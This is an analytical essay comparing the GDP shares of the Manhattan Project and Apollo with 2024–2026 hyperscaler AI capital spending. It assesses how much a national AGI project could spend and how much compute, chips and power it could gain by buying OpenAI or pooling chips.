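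Popular comparisons often leave out this growth. One reader who commented on Wellerstein's article noted that the government committed up to $184.5 billion to rescuing the insurance company AIG in 2008 and 2009, more than six times the cost of the Manhattan Project. The reader concluded that the project would be fairly inconsequential by the standards of modern government. But when each is measured as a share of US GDP at the time, the AIG commitment was only about a third larger, at about 1.3 percent compared with about 1 percent for the whole Manhattan Project.

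A second common error is to compare one year of a company's spending with the cost of the whole project. If a company spends $60 billion on data centres in a year, that is about twice the Manhattan Project's entire cost after inflation. It is also 0.2 percent of GDP, half the share the project took in 1944. The GDP comparison is fairer because it compares single years and accounts for the size of the economy.

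The peak-year share has its own weakness, because the project spent much less in 1942 and 1946. Five years at 0.4 percent of GDP would add up to 2 percent of a year's GDP, about twice what the project cost. Multiplying $122 billion by the number of years would therefore overstate the cost of a whole AI programme on the wartime scale.

The third method is better for that purpose. The usual claim that the project cost about 1 percent of a year's GDP is correct if we count spending through the end of 1946. The Brookings total, which stops at the end of 1945, is 0.84 percent of a year's GDP, and the same share today would be about $257 billion. The choice of year also matters because GDP grew quickly during the war. The full cost was 1.3 percent of 1942 GDP.

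Dividing the total cost by GDP over all the years of the project avoids this problem. Moneyzine does this and gets 0.18 percent, but it divides spending up to 1945 by GDP up to 1946. Using the full $2.19 billion gives 0.21 percent. The same share of today's economy would be about $64 billion a year, or $320 billion over five years, which is close to the $300 billion from the simpler calculation.

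The United States could have spent more on the bomb than any of these figures. By Brookings' count, the bomb project had cost $20 billion in 1996 dollars by August 1945, while the whole war cost about $3.3 trillion. The Army's tanks alone cost $64 billion, more than three times as much as the bomb. The government had already converted the economy to war production, and the Manhattan Project used a small part of the resources it had mobilised. A project of the same relative size in peacetime would have to compete with civilian uses of the money, as Apollo did.

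### Apollo at 0.4 or 0.8 percent

The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's spending in its peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project's. Berg and Ho give 0.8 percent for the peak of the Apollo years, or about $244 billion today. The Congressional Research Service counted only the Apollo programme, while Berg and Ho counted all of NASA, which was also launching satellites and sending probes to other planets.

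That difference should explain the gap, but the numbers in Stine's report are not quite consistent. She writes that NASA's funding peaked in fiscal 1966 at $4.5 billion, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. If $3.0 billion was 0.4 percent of GDP, then $4.5 billion was 0.6 percent. Rounding could raise that to nearly 0.7 percent, but not to 0.8. NASA would have had to spend about $6 billion to reach 0.8 percent.

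NASA did spend about 0.8 percent of GDP in fiscal 1966. Its outlays were about $5.9 billion, or 4.4 percent of the federal budget, and GDP was around $750 billion. The $4.5 billion in Stine's report is probably NASA's research and development budget, which excludes the cost of running the agency and building its facilities. Both percentages are therefore sound, but they measure different things.

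The 0.4 percent figure for Apollo is the better one to compare with the Manhattan Project, because both figures then cover a single programme. Even so, what counts as part of a programme is partly a matter of choice. Stine uses a total of $19.4 billion for Apollo in the dollars of the time, while another NASA account gives $25.4 billion without explaining how it reached that sum. Some analysts include later missions that used Apollo spacecraft, such as the Skylab space station. Brookings leaves out of its Manhattan Project total what the Army Air Forces spent adapting 46 bombers to carry the atomic bomb and training their crews, although that was less than half a percent of the total.

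After inflation, Apollo cost more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project, but the spending was spread over 14 years, and both programmes peaked at the same share of GDP. Apollo took more than twice as large a share of federal outlays, 2.2 percent against 1 percent, because the government was a much smaller part of the economy in 1966 than during the war. Stine stressed that both programmes had a single clear goal and a government customer, which bears on whether AGI suits a crash programme.

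The choice between 0.4 and 0.8 percent has a large effect on estimates for AI. When Berg and Ho calculate how much computing power a national project could buy, they assume it would spend NASA's peak share of GDP, 0.8 percent, or $244 billion a year, for three years. As a share of the economy, the $732 billion total is about two and a half times the whole cost of the Manhattan Project.

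## What private companies spend on AI, and how it compares

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expect their capital spending in 2026 to total between $720 billion and $740 billion. The middle of that range is three times the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho assumed for a national project. These four are the main hyperscalers, the owners of the largest cloud data centres. They run their own services in these data centres, and all but Meta also rent capacity to other businesses, including the labs that train frontier models.

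### Spending from 2024 to 2026

The 2026 forecasts, which the companies gave investors in October, come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The figures for earlier years come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper that took them from company filings. The last column of the table divides each company's 2026 forecast, or the midpoint if the forecast is a range, by a US GDP of $31.5 trillion.

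| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2026 share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $83 billion | $132 billion | $220 billion | 0.70% |
| Alphabet | $53 billion | $91 billion | $195–205 billion | 0.63% |
| Microsoft | $44 billion | $65 billion | $170 billion | 0.54% |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $135–145 billion | 0.44% |
| Total | $219 billion | $360 billion | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |

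Microsoft's figures for 2024 and 2025 cover fiscal years that ended in June, so they understate what it spent in those calendar years.

The forecasts for 2026 rose during the year. In January they totalled just over $640 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. By July Amazon had raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet had added $20 billion to its own. In October Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to outside suppliers delivering capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeds supply. Microsoft was short of finished data centres, and more money could not have fixed that within a few months.

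Most of the 2026 total has already been spent. The four companies spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of the year, including over $210 billion from July to September. Those nine months of spending equal 1.6 percent of GDP for all of 2026, about four times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

### Why other totals differ

Published totals for the same year can differ by $50 billion. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a Financial Times count of $410 billion for the four companies in 2025, compared with $360 billion in the table. Most of the gap comes from Microsoft. According to Wachter and Wachter, the other three spent $295 billion in 2025, so a total of $410 billion implies about $115 billion for Microsoft, while the paper gives $65 billion. The paper's Microsoft figure ends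 in June 2025, so it leaves out six months in which spending was rising fast. The treatment of leases may explain some of the rest.

The Financial Times expected spending of $725 billion for 2026, which is close to the latest total even though Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Microsoft, however, lowered its forecast. Microsoft's earlier guidance was about $190 billion, according to International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

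Leases complicate the comparison because accountants treat some long leases, called finance leases, much like purchases. Fitzgerald includes them and gets $78.7 billion for Amazon in the third quarter. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites a Financial Times figure of $75.8 billion for the same quarter. Meta (2026) includes the principal it repays on finance leases in its capital spending.

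Other counts cover more companies. The NBER paper's headline figure of about $380 billion for 2025 includes $21 billion from Oracle, which builds data centres for AI customers such as OpenAI. Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year. Wachter and Wachter also estimate that xAI and four smaller firms that rent out computing power spent $38 billion in 2025. Adding this sum involves no double counting, because the hyperscalers record what they pay these firms as running costs. The research firm TrendForce counts nine companies, including four Chinese ones, and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives its total for 2026 as $957 billion.

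Calendar-year figures for the same four companies are the most useful for comparisons with GDP. Fitzgerald writes that their spending in the third quarter of 2026 equalled 84 percent of their spending in all of 2024, which puts 2024 at about $250 billion. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are $410 billion and about $730 billion. These figures leave out Oracle, xAI and smaller firms, so they understate total spending by American companies.

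### Almost six times the wartime share

The four companies will spend $730 billion in 2026, or 2.3 percent of a $31.5 trillion GDP. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP in its most expensive year, so the companies' share is 5.8 times as large. They already exceeded the project's peak share in 2024, when they spent about 0.9 percent of GDP, and they spent 1.3 percent in 2025.

The GDP figure comes from Wachter and Wachter, who assumed that dollar GDP would grow by 3 percent in 2026, but it is growing faster. The Ritz Herald's *U.S. Economy Accelerates to 3.4% Growth in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 5.6 percent in the third quarter, based on the government's first estimate. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) later raised the estimate of growth after inflation from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. If dollar GDP grew by 5.6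 percent over the whole year, it would reach about $32.2 trillion. The companies' share would still round to 2.3 percent, and the ratio would fall only from 5.8 to 5.7.

The gap is wider for capital spending alone. At its peak, the Manhattan Project spent roughly 0.3 percent of GDP on plant, and the four companies are investing nearly eight times that share.

The gap is smaller but still large when measured by total cost. The whole Manhattan Project cost about 1 percent of a year's GDP, or some $300 billion of today's GDP. The four companies' spending from 2024 to 2026 adds up to 4.5 percent, counting each year's spending as a share of that year's GDP, or about four and a half times the project's cost. The ratio is below six because two of those three years came before the steepest part of the rise. At the third quarter's pace of about $70 billion a month, the companies spend the equivalent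 of the whole project in a little over four months.

The private telecommunications boom of the late 1990s is a closer precedent for how companies finance this kind of spending. Wachter and Wachter put telecommunications investment at its peak at about 1.5 percent of GDP. The four companies' spending passed that level in 2026.

### What the narrower measures leave

These ratios overstate AI spending in the United States because they count all capital spending. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion, or about 65 percent, of its capital spending in the third quarter, but that division also stores data and runs websites for customers who may use little AI. All four companies also build data centres abroad.

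Epoch AI's method for measuring the data centre boom deals with both problems. Epoch combines US statistics on data centre construction and business spending on computers with its own estimate for networking equipment. For computers, it counts only spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend, assuming that AI explains the excess. This would overstate AI spending if ordinary office computing has grown faster than its old trend, and understate it if companies have cut office computing to pay for AI.

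The same two corrections apply to the company totals. The four companies spent about $150 billion in 2022, before the boom, and roughly the same in 2023. Subtracting $150 billion from $730 billion leaves $580 billion of extra spending. Epoch AI uses a US share of about 70 percent for hyperscalers' capital spending, which puts the US part of the extra spending at $406 billion.

| What the measure counts | 2026 spending | Share of US GDP | Multiple of the wartime 0.4 percent |
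|---|---|---|---|
| All capital spending by the four companies | $730 billion | 2.3% | 5.8 |
| US spending only | $511 billion | 1.6% | 4.1 |
| US spending above the 2022 level | $406 billion | 1.3% | 3.2 |
| The same, average per company | $102 billion | 0.3% | 0.8 |

Ordinary cloud business would probably have grown after 2022 even without the AI boom. If it had grown by 10 percent a year, the amount to subtract would be $220 billion, and the multiple in the third row would fall from 3.2 to 2.8. The companies' combined spending would still far exceed the Manhattan Project's.

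The last row matters because Groves directed all of the bomb project's money towards one goal, while these companies compete with each other. Each of the four spends more than 0.4 percent of GDP by itself before any correction, but none does after both corrections, although Alphabet comes close at 0.38 percent. Several companies may also pay to discover the same thing, which would make their combined spending less effective than the same sum under one command.

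A frontier lab's own budget is a better comparison for a single project, and two companies' spending figures come close to that. Meta trains its own models and has no cloud business that rents out its machines, so it keeps most of its computing power for itself. Its forecast spending of about $140 billion equals 0.44 percent of GDP. But Meta also uses AI to rank posts and target advertisements for billions of people, so only part of the money can go towards more capable models.

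SpaceX, which now owns the lab that makes the Grok models, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua. That is 0.28 percent of GDP, or about 70 percent of the Manhattan Project's peak share, though some of it may be for rockets and satellites. SpaceX has planned to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. If it spends that much, its AI budget will be more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. The plan may be hard to finance because SpaceX's shares have struggled since it went public in June.

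The companies' spending forecasts do not separate training new models from running existing ones for customers, and only training moves a lab directly towards AGI. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took a share of GDP that would equal about $126 billion today, or 31 percent of the $406 billion in the table. If the companies spend less than 31 percent of their total on research and training, that spending is a smaller share of GDP than the Manhattan Project's was at its peak.

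That would be a harsh test, because most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories rather than research. Many of the chips that run models can also train them, so in an emergency a company could move machines from serving customers to training, though it would lose sales.

Dollar totals also overstate the physical effort when prices rise. Meta said earlier in 2026 that it had raised its spending forecast partly because it expected to pay more for components. Much of the money also buys chips made in Taiwan, whereas the Manhattan Project built its plants mainly with American labour and materials. Spending as a share of GDP therefore exaggerates how much of the country's own output goes into AI.

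The comparison still holds for the industry as a whole after these corrections. On the narrowest of the group measures, private companies invest about three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. The evidence is much weaker for any single lab, and a government might still be able to spend more on one AI effort than any company does.

### Where the money comes from

Most of the money comes from the companies' older businesses, such as advertising, online shopping, software and cloud computing. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' operations brought in $498 billion in cash, and they spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, according to a Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, they had $144 billion left after such spending.

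By the third quarter, three of the companies no longer generated enough cash from operations to cover their capital spending. Free cash flow, which is operating cash minus capital spending, was negative by $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta, while Microsoft's was positive by $18.6 billion. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle and finds that the five together spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations generated.

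Lenders and shareholders cover the spending that exceeds operating cash. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital spending was 121 percent of its operating cash in the quarter. The company raised $28.7 billion by selling bonds and $12.4 billion by issuing shares, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). Alphabet and Meta also stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The five companies issued $218 billion in new bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

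Investors have been willing to provide this money partly because sales of computing power are already growing fast, and not only because of hopes about AGI. Amazon (2026) reports that revenue at its cloud division rose 39 percent in a year, to $46 billion in the quarter, and its operating profit was $17.8 billion. Google's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, helped by sales of its own AI chips, and revenue at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew 48 percent.

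But some of those customers depend on the same investors. Anthropic is one of Google's largest cloud customers, and Amazon both supplies and partly owns it. OpenAI signed a new agreement with Amazon's cloud division in the autumn. A lab that loses money pays its cloud bills partly with investors' money, and the cloud company reports the payment as revenue. If investors stopped funding the labs, the hyperscalers would lose revenue just as they needed to repay their own borrowing.

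Suppliers have also begun to finance their buyers. Meta announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua. All three make chips for AI data centres, so they gain when Meta can afford to build more data centres.

Demand from ordinary businesses is steadier. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large US companies between May and July 2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget. But the survey took place before AI shares fell in the autumn, and companies can easily change their budget plans.

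Wachter and Wachter use the amount companies invest in AI to infer how much success those companies must expect. If managers invest only where they expect at least to break even, their plans through 2027 make sense only if AI raises the productivity of their sector about 2.7-fold. This estimate measures the managers' confidence and cannot show that they are right. Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies risk bankruptcy if expected profits do not grow in line with their spending.

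### What could end it

Shareholders could force the companies to slow down. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after its October results, erasing about $500 billion in market value, though slower growth in its search business also worried investors. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, which PYMNTS Intelligence cites, only 16 percent wanted companies to increase capital spending, and 52 percent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months. Total spending could still rise after such a cut if the other companies expanded.

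The companies plan to spend more. Alphabet expects a significant increase in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies will spend $1,090 billion in 2027, or 3.4 percent of GDP. Bank of America's estimate is higher, at $1,163 billion, and LaC News24 reports that spending that much would leave the hyperscalers about $163 billion short of cash. They could then keep building only if lenders and shareholders covered the shortfall.

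The five companies have promised to pay more than $3 trillion in future years, including about $1.3 trillion for leases that have yet to begin, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Some of these payments are spread over decades, and some are unrelated to data centres. These commitments make a sudden stop in spending less likely, but a company whose revenue disappointed would have to cut its uncommitted spending deeply.

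The four companies would have to cut spending by 83 percent to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4 percent. If they went back to their 2024 level of $250 billion, they would still invest 0.8 percent of today's GDP, twice that share.

A smaller fall in private spending could still strengthen the case for public money. A government programme of $126 billion a year would add 17 percent to what the four companies spend now. If their spending returned to its 2024 level, the programme would add 50 percent, and chip makers and builders with idle capacity could fill its orders sooner. The existing stock of machines would also wear out during a long slump. Alphabet puts about 65 percent of its technical spending into servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years.

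If private AI spending fell, the reason would matter as much as the size of the fall. A credit squeeze might stop companies from building data centres that customers still wanted, and the government could step in much as it lends to sound businesses in a crisis. If companies stopped building because better models no longer brought in enough revenue, their decision would be evidence against spending public money on the same goal. Advocates of a crash programme could answer that AGI would have military value that sales do not reflect, as many weapons do. They would have to show that more computing power still brought AGI closer.

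Washington would also have an economic motive. RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) reports that Michael Pearce of the consultancy Oxford Economics expects US growth to be "increasingly reliant on a capex boom". He attributed this to AI, defence and business inventories. If private investment fell sharply, officials might pay for data centres mainly to prevent a recession and describe the programme as a race for AGI. It would tend to spread contracts widely, whereas a crash programme to build AGI would concentrate them on the developer most likely to succeed.

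### The price of buying OpenAI

A government could also buy a leading AI company instead of paying for new data centres. In September, Reuters (2026) relayed in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It had been valued at $852 billion in March. Buying all of OpenAI at the new valuation would cost 4.4 percent of GDP. That is eleven times the share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak year, and about four and a half times the project's total cost as a share of GDP.

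The real price could be quite different. Investors putting in $30 billion would acquire only about 2 percent of the company, and the price they accept for a small holding may not apply to all of it. A buyer who wants control usually has to pay extra, but a threat of compulsory purchase could scare off private buyers and lower the price before the government made an offer.

Buying OpenAI would also use money differently from the Manhattan Project. In 1944 the government hired workers and bought steel that the country could then not use for anything else. In a takeover, the government would buy shares from their owners, probably with borrowed money. OpenAI would still have the same assets and employees, and the former shareholders could invest their $1.4 trillion elsewhere. For this reason, GDP does not count purchases of existing shares.

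Borrowing $1.4 trillion at 4 percent interest would still cost taxpayers $56 billion a year, or nearly 0.2 percent of GDP. The government would own a valuable company in exchange, but the company could lose much of its value if researchers left or customers distrusted a state-owned supplier.

OpenAI was seeking to raise $30 billion by selling new shares, money it could spend on chips and staff. That is 0.1 percent of GDP, a quarter of the wartime share. A government purchase of those shares would speed up the work only if OpenAI could not have raised the same sum privately. OpenAI also reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, which would be worth $70 billion at the same valuation but would raise no money for the company.

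For $1.4 trillion, the government could instead fund Berg and Ho's $244 billion-a-year programme for more than five years. It would have new data centres but not OpenAI's models or researchers, so it would need to find a developer to use the machines. If it took over OpenAI, it would get the models and researchers but would still rely on computing power from other companies, including Oracle and Amazon. It would inherit OpenAI's contracts with these suppliers and have to keep paying them on top of the purchase price.

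## How much computing power a national project could add

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the size of the largest run then known, which produced xAI's Grok 3, and nearly 10,000 times the size of the run that produced OpenAI's GPT-4. They expected a run of this size to come about two years sooner than it would without a project.

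Their imagined project would spend $244 billion a year for three years and take over the AI chips that private companies already had. They assumed ample political support and asked only whether there would be enough chips and electricity. They did not recommend or predict such a project. Figures published since suggest that most of the extra computing power would come from taking over existing chips, and much less from the project's spending.

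### What $244 billion a year would buy

Berg and Ho started with the price of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. They estimated each dollar bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, which implies a price of about $45,000 per chip, presumably including its share of the server. They set aside 20 percent of the budget for costs other than hardware and assumed that a dollar would buy 30 percent more speed each year.

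| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Hardware budget per year, 80 percent of $244 billion | $195 billion |
| Speed of the chips bought in year one | 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP a second |
| Speed of the chips bought in year two | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP a second |
| Speed of the chips bought in year three | 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOP a second |
| All the chips together | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP a second |
| Full speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
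| The same at 40 percent utilisation | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Doubled for 8-bit arithmetic | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves during a training run. The last step doubles the result because the speeds above are for 16-bit numbers, and the chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, major labs now widely use 8-bit numbers in training, so the doubling is reasonable.

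The result is about 5,700 times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although Berg and Ho describe it as about 10,000 times. The timing is a bigger problem, because a 100-day run that finishes by the end of 2027 has to start by 22 September that year, a little over two years after they published. The project could not have spent three full years of funding by then, and two years of funding would support a run of only 6.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

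### Chips that companies were going to buy anyway

Berg and Ho also estimated the number of chips from Nvidia's sales. They took the US share of the company's data-centre revenue for 2023 and 2024 and wrote off the hardware evenly over four years. That left about $99 billion of AI hardware in the country. They then projected that US buyers would spend another $230 billion a year on average.

The old and new chips together would have the computing power of 27 million H100s. Analysts call this 27 million H100 equivalents, and a chip that performs twice as many operations a second as an H100 counts as two. If all the chips ran for 100 days under the same assumptions as before, they would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which rounds to the headline figure. Berg and Ho give 3 × 10²⁹ for this calculation, but the chips would have to run at about 65 percent of their top speed to reach it.

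Private companies were already on course to spend the $230 billion in this calculation, which is nearly as much as the project's budget of $244 billion a year. If public money merely replaced private money, the country would have no more chips than before. The project's advantage would be that one organisation controlled the chips and could use them for a single training run.

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling chips alone would give the project four to five times as much computing power as the largest private effort. They equate this with about a year of progress, because the largest training runs have been growing about four- to fivefold a year. The estimate assumes the project would devote the same share of its chips to its largest run as a company does.

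Pooling explains only part of the gain. Epoch AI puts the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the record grows four- to fivefold a year from there, it will reach 1.6 × 10²⁸ to 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 7 to 12 times larger than that. After pooling, the project would need another factor of roughly 1.5 to 3, which it could get by putting a larger share of its chips into one run.

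Without a national project, a company on the same trend would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP between March and November 2029. The project would therefore be 15 to 23 months ahead, somewhat less than the two years Berg and Ho claim. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* had already concluded that training runs of this size would probably be possible by 2030 without a national project.

### What pooling would gain

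Better data give a lower figure than the estimate of four to five times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100 equivalents. Google DeepMind had 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1.00 million and xAI 0.62 million. The five labs together had 6.1 million, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone.

A project could also take chips from other users. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by then, and about 16 million of those were in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Customs records in Epoch AI's *AI chips* indicate that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. If the same share of the operating total was there, the United States had about 11.5 million H100 equivalents in operation.

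| Chips pooled at the end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | Multiple of OpenAI's | Time gained if runs grow 4 to 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five labs' chips | 6.1 million | 3.5 | 9 to 11 months |
| All AI chips operating in the US | 11.5 million | 6.6 | 14 to 16 months |

Berg and Ho's estimate lies between these two cases, so it holds up fairly well. But the figures for individual labs are uncertain. DeepMind could have had as many as 2.5 million H100 equivalents, which would have made it the leader and cut the gain from merging the five labs to 2.8 times.

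Pooling every chip in the country would be far more disruptive than merging the labs. Large companies use their chips mainly to rent to customers, run their own AI labs, and improve products such as search and advertising, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Seizing the chips used for advertising would damage the businesses that pay for much of the construction.

The government would also have to deal with the companies that own the chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. They use several kinds of chip that need different software, so 6 million pooled H100 equivalents would be less useful for a single training run than 6 million identical chips in one place.

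A project could free more of the labs' chips for research by shutting down their products. OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve customers. If the other labs split theirs the same way, a merged lab that stopped serving customers would have about seven times OpenAI's research computing power. But it would lose its revenue, so the government would have to pay all its costs.

The gain from pooling chips shrinks when the leading lab grows faster than the total supply. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world total tripled. If both rates continued, a pool of all US chips would have 5.0 times OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2026 and 3.7 times at the end of 2027, down from 6.6 times at the end of 2025. A government that waited would gain less from pooling because OpenAI would already have a larger share of the computing power.

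### Ahead on money, behind on the training run

Private investment has passed the 0.8 percent of GDP a year in Berg and Ho's scenario. US investment in data centres, AI hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or about $440 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This measure is narrower than the companies' total capital spending.

The number of chips is also ahead of schedule. US buyers had about 14 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, including chips not yet installed. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that global capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the US total would be about 37 million at the end of 2026. Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia chips, and Google's chips alone made up about a quarter of capacity in 2024. Subtracting that share leaves about 28 million, so the country should reach Berg and Ho's figure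 of 27 million about a year early.

The stock is likely to keep growing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projected 100 million H100 equivalents worldwide by December 2027. If the US share stayed at 72 percent, the United States would have 72 million, well over twice what Berg and Ho expected.

Training runs have not kept pace. Grok 4's run was still the largest known in July 2026, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times larger. Labs have disclosed little about their recent models, so a run larger than Grok 4's may well have taken place. But secrecy alone cannot explain the gap, because no company has enough chips to complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

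OpenAI uses much of its computing power for work other than final training runs. At the end of 2025, all its chips together could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 24 times the total used to train Grok 4. But half of that capacity served customers, and in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments instead of final training runs. A national project would also need many such experiments, and its researchers couldn't test anything new during a training run that used every chip.

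### Why public orders would displace private ones

A government that wanted AI chips quickly would bid for a supply that is nearly fixed for several months. Each chip needs a processor, a stack of very fast memory and advanced packaging to join the two. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor production. A project could take processor capacity from phone makers, but it would still lack the memory and packaging to turn the processors into AI chips.

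The factory makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Installation can then take a few weeks to a few months. In the next four months, even a DX rating would mainly let the government take chips already in production for other buyers.

Taking those chips from American companies would leave the national total unchanged. The government could raise the total by taking chips bound for foreign buyers, though not by much. About 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to China, including chips made there. If the United States received all the rest, its share would rise from 72 to 90 percent, giving it 25 percent more chips than it gets now. Most of the additional chips would otherwise have gone to friendly countries.

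Supply is more flexible over a year or two. Private demand was enough to make the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expand its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. TSMC and the memory makers worry about being left with idle capacity if the boom ends, so a government promise to buy chips for five years might persuade them to build more factories than they otherwise would. This is the strongest argument for public spending, but such a promise would add little computing power to a training run in 2027.

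Even if the government could buy all the chips it wanted, a new laboratory would start far behind. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions for the third year of their project, $244 billion would buy about 7.3 million H100 equivalents in 2027. OpenAI was on course to have about 7 million by the end of 2026, if it quadrupled its computing power again. After a year of spending, the government would therefore have about as much computing power as OpenAI would have had before the project began.

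It could instead give the chips to the leading company. If OpenAI tripled its stock to 21 million in 2027, another 7.3 million would increase it by about a third. At that rate of growth, OpenAI would reach the same total about three months later without help. By comparison, merging the five labs would gain 9 to 11 months and require no new chips.

The companies were also not obviously short of money. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing power. Extra public demand could simply raise prices. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in early 2026 as supply tightened. A similar rise in purchase prices would cancel a year of the improvement in value that Berg and Ho assumed. They acknowledge leaving out such price effects.

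Money could matter more after the leading labs have absorbed most of the world's AI chips. Their computing power could then grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth from that point would require total AI investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A $244 billion programme would add about a quarter to that total, which would help but not sustain fourfold growth.

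### Seven gigawatts in one place

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100 equivalents would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. They assumed all the chips would be at one site, which makes it harder to supply the power but easier for the chips to exchange data.

The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. At the power draw of an H100 server, 27 million H100s would need about 34 gigawatts, or 38 with cooling and other overheads. Berg and Ho cut this roughly in half because newer chips use less energy for each operation, then multiplied by the utilisation rate of 0.4. But a chip waiting for data still draws considerable power, and the site must be able to supply the peak. Without the utilisation adjustment, the estimate is about 18 gigawatts.

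Other data also suggest a higher figure. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's 15 million H100 equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At that ratio, 27 million would need at least 18 gigawatts. Newer chips should need less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to hold 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, and the site's planned capacity is about 1.6 gigawatts. Holding 27 million would take just over seven such sites, with a total capacity of about 12 gigawatts.

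No existing site comes close. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.04 gigawatts in November 2026. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. These estimates are based on satellite images, permits and similar evidence, and about four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They exclude cooling, which adds perhaps a fifth.

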